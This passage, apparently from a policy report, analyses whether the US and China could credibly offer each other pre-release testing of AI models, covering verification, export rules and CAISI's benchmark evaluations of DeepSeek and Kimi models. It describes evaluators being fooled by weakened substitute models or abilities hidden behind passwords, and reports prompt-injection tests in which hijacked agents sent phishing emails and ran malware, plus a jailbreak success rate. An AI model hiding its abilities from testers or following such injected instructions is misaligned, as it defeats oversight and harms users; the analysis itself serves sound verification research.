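Cowhey (1993) argues in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment* that domestic constraints can hold leaders to a commitment even when international circumstances don't. His evidence is how the United States and Japan behaved towards international trade and security arrangements. Domestic politics also affects how well foreigners can check whether a country is keeping its word. The electoral system, the division of powers and the openness of politics all matter. The separation of powers makes it hard for an American president to promise a law, but it would also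 make that law hard to undo once Congress had passed it.

Threats from some autocracies appear to be about as credible as threats from democracies. In military disputes between 1946 and 1999, threats from established one-party regimes met resistance at about the same estimated rate as those from democracies, roughly 27%. For regimes built around one man, the rate was 48%. The likely reason is that senior party figures can remove a leader who backs down, and foreigners know it. In a personal dictatorship, the leader controls the security services and appointments, so nobody can punish him.

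Which group China now belongs to is debatable. It has a strong ruling party, but power has become much more concentrated under Xi Jinping, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms. The figures also concern threats of force, which are different from promises about AI testing. A leader who breaks a promise suffers politically at home only if people there disapprove. Many Chinese officials might quietly approve of misleading American testers, and many people in Congress might approve of misleading Chinese ones.

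### Whether Beijing's control makes its offer reliable

The argument in Beijing's favour is that it can make companies do what it has promised. A developer that ignored the 30-day offer would have no filing number for its chatbot, and agencies with much broader powers stand behind the CAC. Beijing would also find it hard to blame a company if the testers were turned away. Putnam notes that a government may try to pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. That excuse is less plausible when the government has more control, so a Chinese failure to deliver would look deliberate and would probably do Beijing more harm.

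The objection is that the same power lets Beijing control what the testers see. It could have the company supply a weaker model, or one that hides an ability until the user enters a password. It could also keep the best model for internal use, which the offer does not cover. A dishonest company could do most of this alone, but the state could also coordinate several companies, give them the testers' questions, and keep employees and journalists quiet.

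*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying problem in its discussion of controls on personnel. A state can show inspectors in great detail how it manages its staff and still secretly influence those staff through loyalty tests and threats. It has many ways to affect what happens, and it usually can't prove that it hasn't used them. Promising to leave the developers alone wouldn't help much, because the testers couldn't check that either.

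The suspicion makes a clean result much less reassuring, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose American testers think there is an even chance that a Chinese model has a dangerous hacking ability, and that an honest test would detect that ability four times out of five if it exists. A clean result would then lower their estimate from 50% to about 17%. If they also think there is an even chance that Beijing would rig the test of a dangerous model, the same result would lower it only to about 38%. A bad result would still convince them, since Beijing has little reason to fake a failure. A test that Beijing might rig is therefore still worth having, mostly because it could reveal a dangerous ability.

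Schelling observes that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, because an honest person can call on an outside witness, such as a doctor or an auditor. Penalties for fraud also help. A tax return is good evidence of income partly because lying on it is a crime. For the same reason, the signed assessments in a Chinese filing are somewhat credible to the CAC. They are less persuasive abroad, because the government that would punish a false report is the one whose honesty is in doubt.

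Testers have a few ways to catch a substitution. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest repeating the tests once the public can use the model and checking whether the results are about the same. This takes little work but isn't very precise. With 500 fresh questions in each round, a difference of five or six percentage points in the success rate could easily be chance. Developers also often change a model between outside testing and release for innocent reasons. And a repeated test won't reveal an ability hidden behind a password if the public version hides it the same way.

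Chinese companies' habit of publishing weights helps much more. If the company posts the weights after the 30 days, American testers can rerun the old questions on the published copy, using their own computers, and then retrain it to look for hidden abilities. Beijing's promise about such a model would be easier to check than an American promise about a closed one. Testers still wouldn't know whether the company has something better in-house. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders can often infer from economic effects that a country is using more capable AI, but they say two uses may be hard to detect, cyber operations and AI development, which are among the uses a rival would most want to know about.

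Employees could fill part of the gap. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviewing the people who build the models and offering whistleblowers protected channels and asylum. They consider both feasible within a year because neither needs new technology. The interviews would need a neutral location, and the reporting channels would have to withstand intense state surveillance. A Chinese engineer with family at home would still take an enormous risk.

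### Whether Washington's openness makes up for its weak hold

Washington has more trouble delivering what it offers. Its testing agreements depend on the companies' goodwill and on officials' interest, and neither is stable. A new president could revoke Executive Order 14409, as Trump revoked Biden's order. A treaty would be more durable, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An executive agreement doesn't need a Senate vote, but a later president could withdraw from it fairly easily.

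American companies can also resist their government, as Anthropic did in its court case against the Pentagon. To a Chinese negotiator, Washington must seem unable to guarantee what its own developers will do. Washington can also use a company's resistance as an excuse, which Beijing can't. If an American company shut out the Chinese testers, Beijing would struggle to tell whether the White House had tried to prevent it or had suggested it.

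A lapse in access is at least usually visible. If the account stops working on day 16, the testers know they have learned nothing from the remaining 14 days, and their government can react. A staged test is worse than a cancelled one in this respect, because it may leave the testers confident in a wrong conclusion. In the earlier calculation, a cancelled test would leave their estimate at 50%, where it began, and they would know to take precautions.

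Cheating would also be harder to hide in the United States. If a company gave Chinese testers a weakened copy of a new model, Apollo Research or the British institute might be testing the real one in the same month, and their published results would show abilities the Chinese testers had not found. A lawsuit could bring internal documents into court, and the company's employees could talk to reporters. Journalists soon learned even the scope of the White House's secret framework.

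Despite the leaks, much of the framework is still unknown to outsiders. CAISI has stopped publishing most of its work, and the NSA is much better at keeping secrets than the Commerce Department. If the NSA ran the accounts for foreign testers, Beijing would have good reason to doubt that American journalists would discover a trick. Exposure would also come after the fact, possibly months after a government had relied on a false result.

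The same openness might be less useful to Chinese officials than an American would expect. They would have to believe that American newspapers and courts are independent, at a time when the administration is pressing companies hard in private. But they would only need to think it unlikely that every newspaper and testing firm would stay silent, which doesn't require trusting any single one.

For the 30-day offer, then, Beijing is probably better placed to deliver the test, and Washington to be believed about the result. Some exceptions matter in practice, since a Chinese model with published weights is easy to check afterwards and an American model that only the NSA and its developer have seen is not. The access a government has actually used at home helps predict, imperfectly, whether it will deliver the test, but it hardly helps predict whether the rival will believe what it sees.

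### Where research on verification stands

Recent papers on verifying AI agreements do not seem to test directly whether a government can offer a rival more access than it has itself. They focus on how one country could check another's compliance, and mostly assume that each government can get its companies to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart come close to the question by asking readers to imagine the United States and China checking a bilateral agreement. But they assume strong political will and governments that play a major role in AI development themselves, which largely removes the problem of a reluctant developer.

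*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats domestic regulation and bilateral agreements as separate scenarios with different needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that verification has benefits in both settings, which suggests that tools built for one could serve the other. Even if the technology carries over, a government that lacks access at home may or may not be able to promise it abroad.

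Harack, Trager and colleagues come closest to this question when they distinguish direct from indirect verification. In direct verification, a foreign state or an international body examines the activity itself. In indirect verification, a domestic regulator examines it and outsiders check the regulator. They expect the inspected country to prefer indirect verification, which protects its secrets, and the inspecting country to prefer direct verification, which gives better information. Exercised access would matter a great deal under indirect verification, because a regulator can't report on models it has never examined. However, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume direct verification for the rest of their analysis.

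Their main technical proposal also challenges the upper-limit claim. The two countries would build a data centre on neutral ground and verify its hardware together. A developer's model and a rival's secret tests would go in, and only the results would come out. A government could then offer its rival a check that it had never carried out at home, without itself seeing the model or the questions. They estimate that a crash programme could provide politically workable checks for a few key data centres in about a year, and that more robust systems would take one to three years. Harack's 2026 article adds that present security technology is probably good enough to protect commercial models but shouldn't be trusted to protect state secrets from a determined great power.

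Even a perfect facility would need someone to load the right model. Scher and Thiergart say that trusted outside evaluations almost certainly require developers to participate, though not necessarily to be honest. An American company could decline to send its model, and a Chinese one could send a lesser model on official instructions. Better technology can let a government offer a rival a test of a model it hasn't seen itself, but the government still has to get the developer to take part.

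## Whether access held at home can be passed to a foreign government

A government that already tests its own developers' models has much of what a foreign examiner would need. The head-start claim is that existing access is therefore easier to extend abroad than access the government would first have to create. This claim is about time and cost, so it could be true even if the upper-limit claim is false.

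Much of the work of testing a model comes before anyone questions it. Testers have to agree with the developer on which version to examine, set up secure accounts, write the questions and learn how to get the model's best performance. CAISI has done this more than 40 times. It has contacts at five companies and can call on specialists from other agencies and work in classified settings. If Washington invited foreign testers, CAISI could ask the developer to open a second account for them on a version CAISI already uses. In China, the CAC's reviewers already have a test account for each public chatbot they examine, and CAICT's voluntary tests cover some of the dangers that would interest American testers.

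Some of these assets would not transfer. American officials would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials into a classified testing room, and a bank of test questions about Chinese history would be of little use to a foreign government that wants to know whether a model can hack. CAISI also has few staff and a budget of $10 million a year, so it could supervise foreign visitors only by testing fewer American models. The head start therefore consists mostly of know-how and contacts, and its value depends on what companies, security officials and export law allow.

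### Promises of confidentiality

Companies show CAISI unreleased models partly because they expect it to keep what it learns private. The terms of its agreements are not public, but they probably include confidentiality requirements like those in the executive order. Such requirements limit the government's freedom to pass its access on to a foreign government.

A developer can waive its own confidentiality, for example through an agreement naming foreign bodies that may see certain results. But CAISI would have to negotiate this with each company, and a company with an embarrassing result would have the most reason to refuse. Conner notes that it is also unclear whether the secret White House framework would let a willing company help.

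Beijing would probably find consent easier to get. Article 19 of the Measures forbids officials only from passing on trade secrets unlawfully, so they could still make a transfer that the law permits, and few Chinese companies would openly resist one. But companies might then show the CAC's reviewers as little as possible, especially if they thought the information would reach American competitors.

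### Results that governments want to keep secret

Suppose CAISI finds that a model can break into 12 of 20 simulated company networks. If it tells Beijing how the model did so, it may reveal a method of attack. If it gives only the score, it still tells Beijing roughly what an American hacker could do with the model. It could instead report that the model is below the government's threshold, but Beijing would learn little from that, because the threshold is classified.

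Officials now also use CAISI's findings in export decisions. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July 2026 that the department relies on CAISI to assess the risks of frontier models (S&P Global, 2026). That gives officials another reason to keep the findings private, since a rival could use them to predict which models Washington might restrict next.

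Some results become safer to share once the developer has fixed the problem. A description of the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent was much less useful to an attacker after OpenAI had repaired them. Two governments could agree to wait for a fix before exchanging findings. That wouldn't work for a dangerous ability of the model itself, which a developer can't patch so easily.

### American export rules

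The United States has a rule restricting the export of model weights but does not enforce it. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered advanced chips. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that the rule requires a licence to send the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations to any country, unless an exception applies. Officials would by default approve licences for a list of allies that includes Australia, Canada and France, and refuse them for other countries, including China.

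The rule exempts open-weight models. It also exempts closed models that are less powerful than the best open ones, even if they exceed the computing threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule therefore covers fewer models whenever someone publishes a better open model.

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that the rule was still legally in effect as of 12 May 2026. The law firm Pillsbury warns exporters that violations have a five-year limitation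 period, so officials could later pursue a company that sent weights abroad today.

A tester who only sends questions never receives the weights, but BIS treated remote use as an export in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, contrary to its own earlier practice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the regulations, because a user sees only the answers and never the weights, architecture or source code. The government would probably reply that a rival could train its own model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, which is also possible but laborious. BIS does not count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

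Congress may settle the question by giving BIS the power it claimed. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It was still pending at the end of June. The bill mainly addresses Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes that the bill could also change how BIS interprets its authority over remote access to AI models.

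Mayer Brown explains that one of the two provisions cited in the June letter concerns the risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That provision would apply much more naturally to a Chinese government tester, whose employer might share what he learned with the intelligence services, than it did to most of Anthropic's customers, including Canadian programmers.

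Bringing the testers to the United States would not avoid these rules. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Letting a Chinese specialist read a model's weights in an American laboratory would therefore probably count as an export to China. An interface that let the specialist run analyses without seeing the weights would be more likely to fall outside the rule. Having American testers type in questions from their Chinese counterparts might not help, since the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check for indirect as well as direct use by foreign nationals.

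Washington can also block access more easily than it can permit it. Kessler told the committee that a letter like the one to Anthropic does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review export licence applications. If the White House promised a foreign government a test that required a licence, those three departments could object, but the Commerce Department could stop the test on its own.

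### China's draft export controls

China's proposed rules would place fairly few restrictions on a foreign tester who doesn't need a copy of closed weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft, which the Commerce Ministry published on 16 October 2026, lists 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

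| What a foreign tester wants | American export rules | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Outside the weights rule | Exempt |
| Questions through an interface | Traditionally no licence, but the June 2026 letter required one for two models | Not covered |
| A copy of closed weights | Licence required on paper but not enforced; refusal presumed for China | Covered if it means deploying a restricted model overseas |

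Under this draft, CAISI would not need a Chinese export licence to query a Chinese chatbot from Washington, or to download a published model and retrain it. The draft also seems to let a developer give CAISI an account to use a copy of its model without safeguards, because the exclusion depends on how a foreigner reaches the model, not on which version it is. Beijing may not have intended this and could close the gap in the final list.

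The exemption for public technology helps less with testing before release. Sending a model's weights abroad for an early test could still require a licence, even if the company plans to publish them later. The same would apply to putting a restricted model in a jointly verified data centre on neutral ground, as Harack, Trager and colleagues propose. This would need permission from Beijing and probably from Washington too.

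Even where the draft requires no licence, it gives foreigners no right to test a model. The company would have to open an account for them before launch, and the CAC would have to tolerate it. But the draft removes one obstacle, and it is clearer on remote access than American law has been since June.

### The British testing episode of September 2026

In September 2026, the White House kept British testers away from new American models just by asking the developers. Britain's AI Security Institute had often tested leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them.

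Politico relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The American official said that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

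Anthropic seems to have complied with the request. It had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to add foreign partners quickly. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute. OpenAI's response to the request is less clear, and the company declined to comment.

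The White House reversed the ban within weeks. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the change followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and also covered Google DeepMind. It came too late for the institute to test the 22 September models before their release.

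Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while the other accounts describe a request. The companies may not have seen much difference. Kessler had told Congress in July that developers knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they bypassed the voluntary route, and the government had shown in June what those tools could do.

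The episode counts against the head-start claim because having its own testers gave the United States a reason to make Britain wait until they finished. Waiting is a burden on developers, who want to release their models. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 September. American officials test it for 30 days, American companies spend the next 30 repairing their systems, and Chinese testers then get 30 days. The company can't release the model until 30 November. If all three periods ran at once, it could release the model on 1 October, but American officials would have to let Chinese testers use it before American companies had finished their repairs.

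If even an ally has to wait, a rival can expect to wait longer or be refused. The stated worry was that a model might find weaknesses in American systems, which China is much more likely than Britain to exploit. Theft is another concern. Butcher quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, as saying that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. An official who agreed with him would be reluctant to also give such a country an account.

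The comparison with Britain may be too pessimistic in some respects. The White House asked only for a delay, and it relented after a minister objected. China could offer access to its own leading models in return, which Britain could not match. The argument for securing American systems first applies mainly to hacking. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen would not put networks at risk in the same way, though officials might have other reasons to refuse such a test.

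### What earlier joint testing involved

The strongest evidence that governments can test models together comes from Britain and the United States. Their institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release in 2024, when the American institute was still new. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the British institute and several private organisations in the weeks before launch. It says that they and its own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and that nobody found a universal method of doing so.

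The statement does not specify whether the Americans went first, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that this was always the policy. It shows that both governments could work on the same unreleased product within a few weeks. The developer gave each of them access, so the American government did not have to pass on its own access and only had to not object. On 12 June it did object, with a directive broad enough to cut off the British testers along with every other foreign national.

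The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies that did not include China, shared even less access. Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Anyone could download Llama's weights, so no institute needed another government's permission to examine the model. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The institutes pooled their tests and compared their results, which was useful because differences in how testers word the instructions or set up a model can change its scores.

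### Sharing access, results and methods

A government can pass on access to a model, test results or test methods. Methods are the easiest to share, because a foreign government can use them on its own models without seeing anyone else's trade secrets. China has already published its sample sizes and pass marks in TC260-003. CAISI could explain how it gives a model a long hacking task, how it decides whether the model has succeeded, and how many attempts it allows. A CAC reviewer who wanted to test for more than forbidden content would learn a lot from that.

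Not every method is safe to share, because some test questions are themselves dangerous and the American hacking benchmark is classified. The two governments could still share the design of a test and each write their own questions.

Test results are harder to share. They needn't include any part of the model, but the company may have to consent, and security officials may want to remove the most useful details. The recipient also has to decide whether to believe the results. It can repeat a test if the model's weights are published, but with a closed model it mostly has to trust the government that reports the result, and rivals have little reason to do that.

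Access is the hardest thing to pass on, because the developer must agree, the government must tolerate it, and an export licence may be needed. It is also the most valuable to a rival, who could ask questions that the host's testers had not thought of. Some forms of access are much easier to share. Testers can already download published weights, and an account for a released chatbot gives away little that the public doesn't have. A pre-release copy of a model without its safeguards would be far more sensitive, though CAISI often gets one.

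The head start is therefore largest for methods and smallest for access to closed, unreleased models. The two governments could begin by agreeing on a test design. Each would then run the test on its own models and report the scores. After release, each could repeat part of the test on the other's models through the public interface, which China's draft would allow without a licence and which American law allowed until at least June 2026. This would catch a crude lie about a public chatbot but would not help with a model that the company kept internal.

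## What each government could demand, and what the talks have produced

A government that wants access to a rival's models can offer access to its own in return, or demand access without offering any. According to the consistency claim, a government cannot credibly demand from a rival what it does not require of its own developers.

### Why a government's own practice might limit its demands

If Washington demanded that Beijing make every Chinese developer submit new models for hacking tests before release, Beijing could reply that American law does not require this of American developers. Any third country could check the reply in a few minutes, and the two sides would then be arguing about American law instead of Chinese models.

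The reply is persuasive partly because testing is a burden, so a country that imposed it only on its rival would gain an advantage. Beijing is aware of this. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that it has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up with the United States. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that when Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi twice spoke of "respect, fairness and reciprocity" in other parts of the relationship.

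Each government may also judge the other's motives by its demands. If Washington demanded compulsory testing of Chinese models, Beijing might suspect that it mainly wanted to slow Chinese companies down, because American officials haven't required such testing at home, where they have much more power. A government that already requires its own companies to test their models has given fairly good evidence that it takes the danger seriously.

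Reputation matters too, because Washington would probably want other countries to help pressure Beijing, and those countries would have less reason to enforce a rule that Washington had not applied to itself.

### Demands that succeeded without a good example

States often demand that others follow rules they don't fully accept themselves. The United States tells China to respect the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in the South China Sea, although the Senate has never approved the convention, as Chinese officials regularly point out. The United States still makes the demand, but it hasn't changed Chinese behaviour much, so this example arguably supports the consistency claim.

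American tax law is a better counterexample. A 2010 law requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans or face a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States. Most large banks complied because they needed American business, even though Washington has never joined the wider system in which about a hundred other countries exchange such information automatically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to the rest, although in 1967 President Johnson thought it worth promising to open American civilian nuclear plants to inspection.

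A long dispute over company audits is closer to the AI case, since it was about American inspectors' access to Chinese records. A 2002 law let an American board inspect any firm that audits companies listed on American stock exchanges. The rule applied to American and foreign auditors alike, but Beijing kept the inspectors out for most of the next two decades. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that would expel Chinese companies from American exchanges if the inspectors were shut out for three years in a row. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time.

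It took a threat to open the audit files, because consistency alone had not been enough. A consistent demand can therefore fail without leverage, and enough leverage can secure even an inconsistent one. But a government that asks another to do more than it does itself will probably still need more leverage.

Both governments can use export controls as leverage. Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China has ordered few Nvidia H200s, the best chips it may still buy, as it tries to build its own. If he is right, the threat to withhold them is becoming less effective. Beijing controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and restricted their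 export in 2025 in response to American tariffs.

Neither government has publicly linked these controls to model access. American negotiators kept chips out of the September 2026 AI talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What Washington could demand

Washington would struggle to demand that China require pre-deployment testing while testing in the United States is voluntary. American negotiators could point out that the leading American companies take part anyway and that CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations. Beijing could answer that launching an unreviewed chatbot is illegal in China but not in the United States.

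Open-weight models would make the demand even more awkward. The White House's framework reportedly exempts them, and several of China's leading developers publish their weights. If Washington insisted on testing DeepSeek's models before publication, it would be asking Beijing for something it had decided not to ask of American companies that release open models. Beijing could also use the usual defence of the exemption, which is that open models lag behind the best closed ones, because Chinese open models do too.

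Washington could avoid part of the problem by demanding that Beijing achieve a result rather than pass a law. Each government would promise that competent testers would examine every model above an agreed level of hacking ability before its release, and would choose how to keep that promise. Beijing could use the CAC's filing process, and Washington could use CAISI's agreements with developers. But both governments would need to see the threshold, and the American one is classified. Washington also couldn't make the promise for a developer that hadn't signed an agreement.

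Beijing could carry out the original demand more easily than Washington could, by adding questions about hacking to its existing review of chatbots. But Beijing also has an easy excuse for refusing the demand.

### What Beijing could demand

Beijing could ask Washington to ensure that American models are tested for dangerous abilities such as hacking and helping with biological weapons. American negotiators could reply that neither is among the 31 risks for which Chinese providers must test their own models. That reply is weaker than in 2024, because official guidance and CAICT's voluntary tests now focus more on such dangers. But a Chinese company can still get its filing number without passing a hacking test.

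The American reply is also weak because CAISI already runs such tests, so Washington could hardly call them unreasonable. The two governments would soon be arguing over whether Beijing may see the results, and Washington could answer that Beijing doesn't show Americans its assessment reports.

The consistency claim concerns only what the government making the demand does at home, but what the other government already does may matter as much. Washington can ask Beijing to add questions to the review that companies must undergo before launch, and Beijing can ask for the scores from Washington's tests of hacking ability. Each request would extend an existing practice, which is easier to agree to than starting a new one and harder to dismiss as impossible.

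### Market entry as a demand for access

An American company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China already has to give officials the same documents and test account as a Chinese company, because China's Measures also cover foreign services offered there. Article 20 provides for blocking foreign services that break the rules.

Beijing's demand of foreign developers is almost exactly what it asks of its own. Trade lawyers use the term "national treatment" for treating foreign and domestic suppliers alike. A foreign company may dislike the rules about political content, but Chinese companies must follow them too.

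Even so, the demand has given Chinese officials little access to leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so they have nothing to file. American companies that sell other products there can use a Chinese model instead. In February 2025, for example, Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China, so the CAC did not get an American model to examine.

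A company filing a model with Beijing could submit a version trained separately for China, and officials would question that version with its filters on. They would learn how it answered questions about Chinese politics, but little about what the company's best model could do for the American military.

Washington could try something similar by making Chinese companies pass a CAISI test before they offer a chatbot to Americans. The Commerce Department can restrict technology from countries it considers adversaries, and in January 2025 it used that power to bar Chinese software from internet-connected cars. This rule would fall short of national treatment, because American chatbots don't have to pass such a test. It would also have limited effect. If DeepSeek refused the test, it could no longer offer its app in the United States, but American companies could still run its published weights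 on their own servers.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Washington doesn't need to demand anything for published Chinese models, because CAISI can download the weights. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

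The larger differences were in security. In some of the tests, testers set the models up as agents and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The jailbreak result matters most for people who use DeepSeek's model unmodified, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

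CAISI also examined political content and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The CAC tests chatbots on some of the same subjects but has very different criteria for a wrong answer. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced CAISI's results as proof that American AI "dominates", which is unlikely to have persuaded Chinese readers that the evaluation was neutral.

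The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 was more informative about ability. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud computers and gave it nine benchmarks in five fields. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives these scores, among others:

| Benchmark | What the model must do | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
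| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer expert-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing that assigns each AI model a single ability level, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of about 28 points. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, the formula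 gives Opus 4.6 a 75% chance of success and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The gap is small on well-known public benchmarks but large on the hacking challenges and on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. An outside examiner with the weights and some private questions could therefore learn something that the developer's report would not have shown.

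In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known vulnerability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models, which the comparison did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

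These tests largely meet the consistency claim's standard, because CAISI runs American models on the same benchmarks. Publication of the results is less even-handed, since the Kimi K3 assessment was published despite the White House's June halt on publishing model reviews.

Beijing can't easily do the same to the best American models, because their developers don't release the weights. Chinese officials could try to query the models through ordinary accounts, but the companies don't accept customers in mainland China, and a large volume of queries from there would look like distillation. On 8 September 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models this way, probably with "Chinese government awareness". Lim and Kok report that China rejected the accusation as groundless. A Chinese tester who used a disguised account for an honest safety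 test would risk the same accusation.

Washington therefore has less to gain than Beijing from negotiating over access to released models. That could change if Chinese developers stop publishing the weights of their best models. If DeepSeek began to withhold weights under its new approval policy, CAISI would have to test the models through DeepSeek's own service or ask for more access.

### The talks from Geneva to Washington

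The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans described their approach to safety and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. The governments held no second round under President Biden, but in November 2024 he and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

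The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors". He attributed Beijing's interest to the American lead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The leaders also discussed a regular AI dialogue but did not formally establish one.

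Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026 and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's state news agency Xinhua called the discussions "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, though the earlier Geneva talks have a better claim to being the first. She adds that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

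A near miss earlier in the year may have helped. 王 (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for Iranian nuclear weapons, and American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. CNN published the story two days before the New York meeting. Neither government has publicly connected the near miss to the meeting, so the link is 王's inference from the dates.

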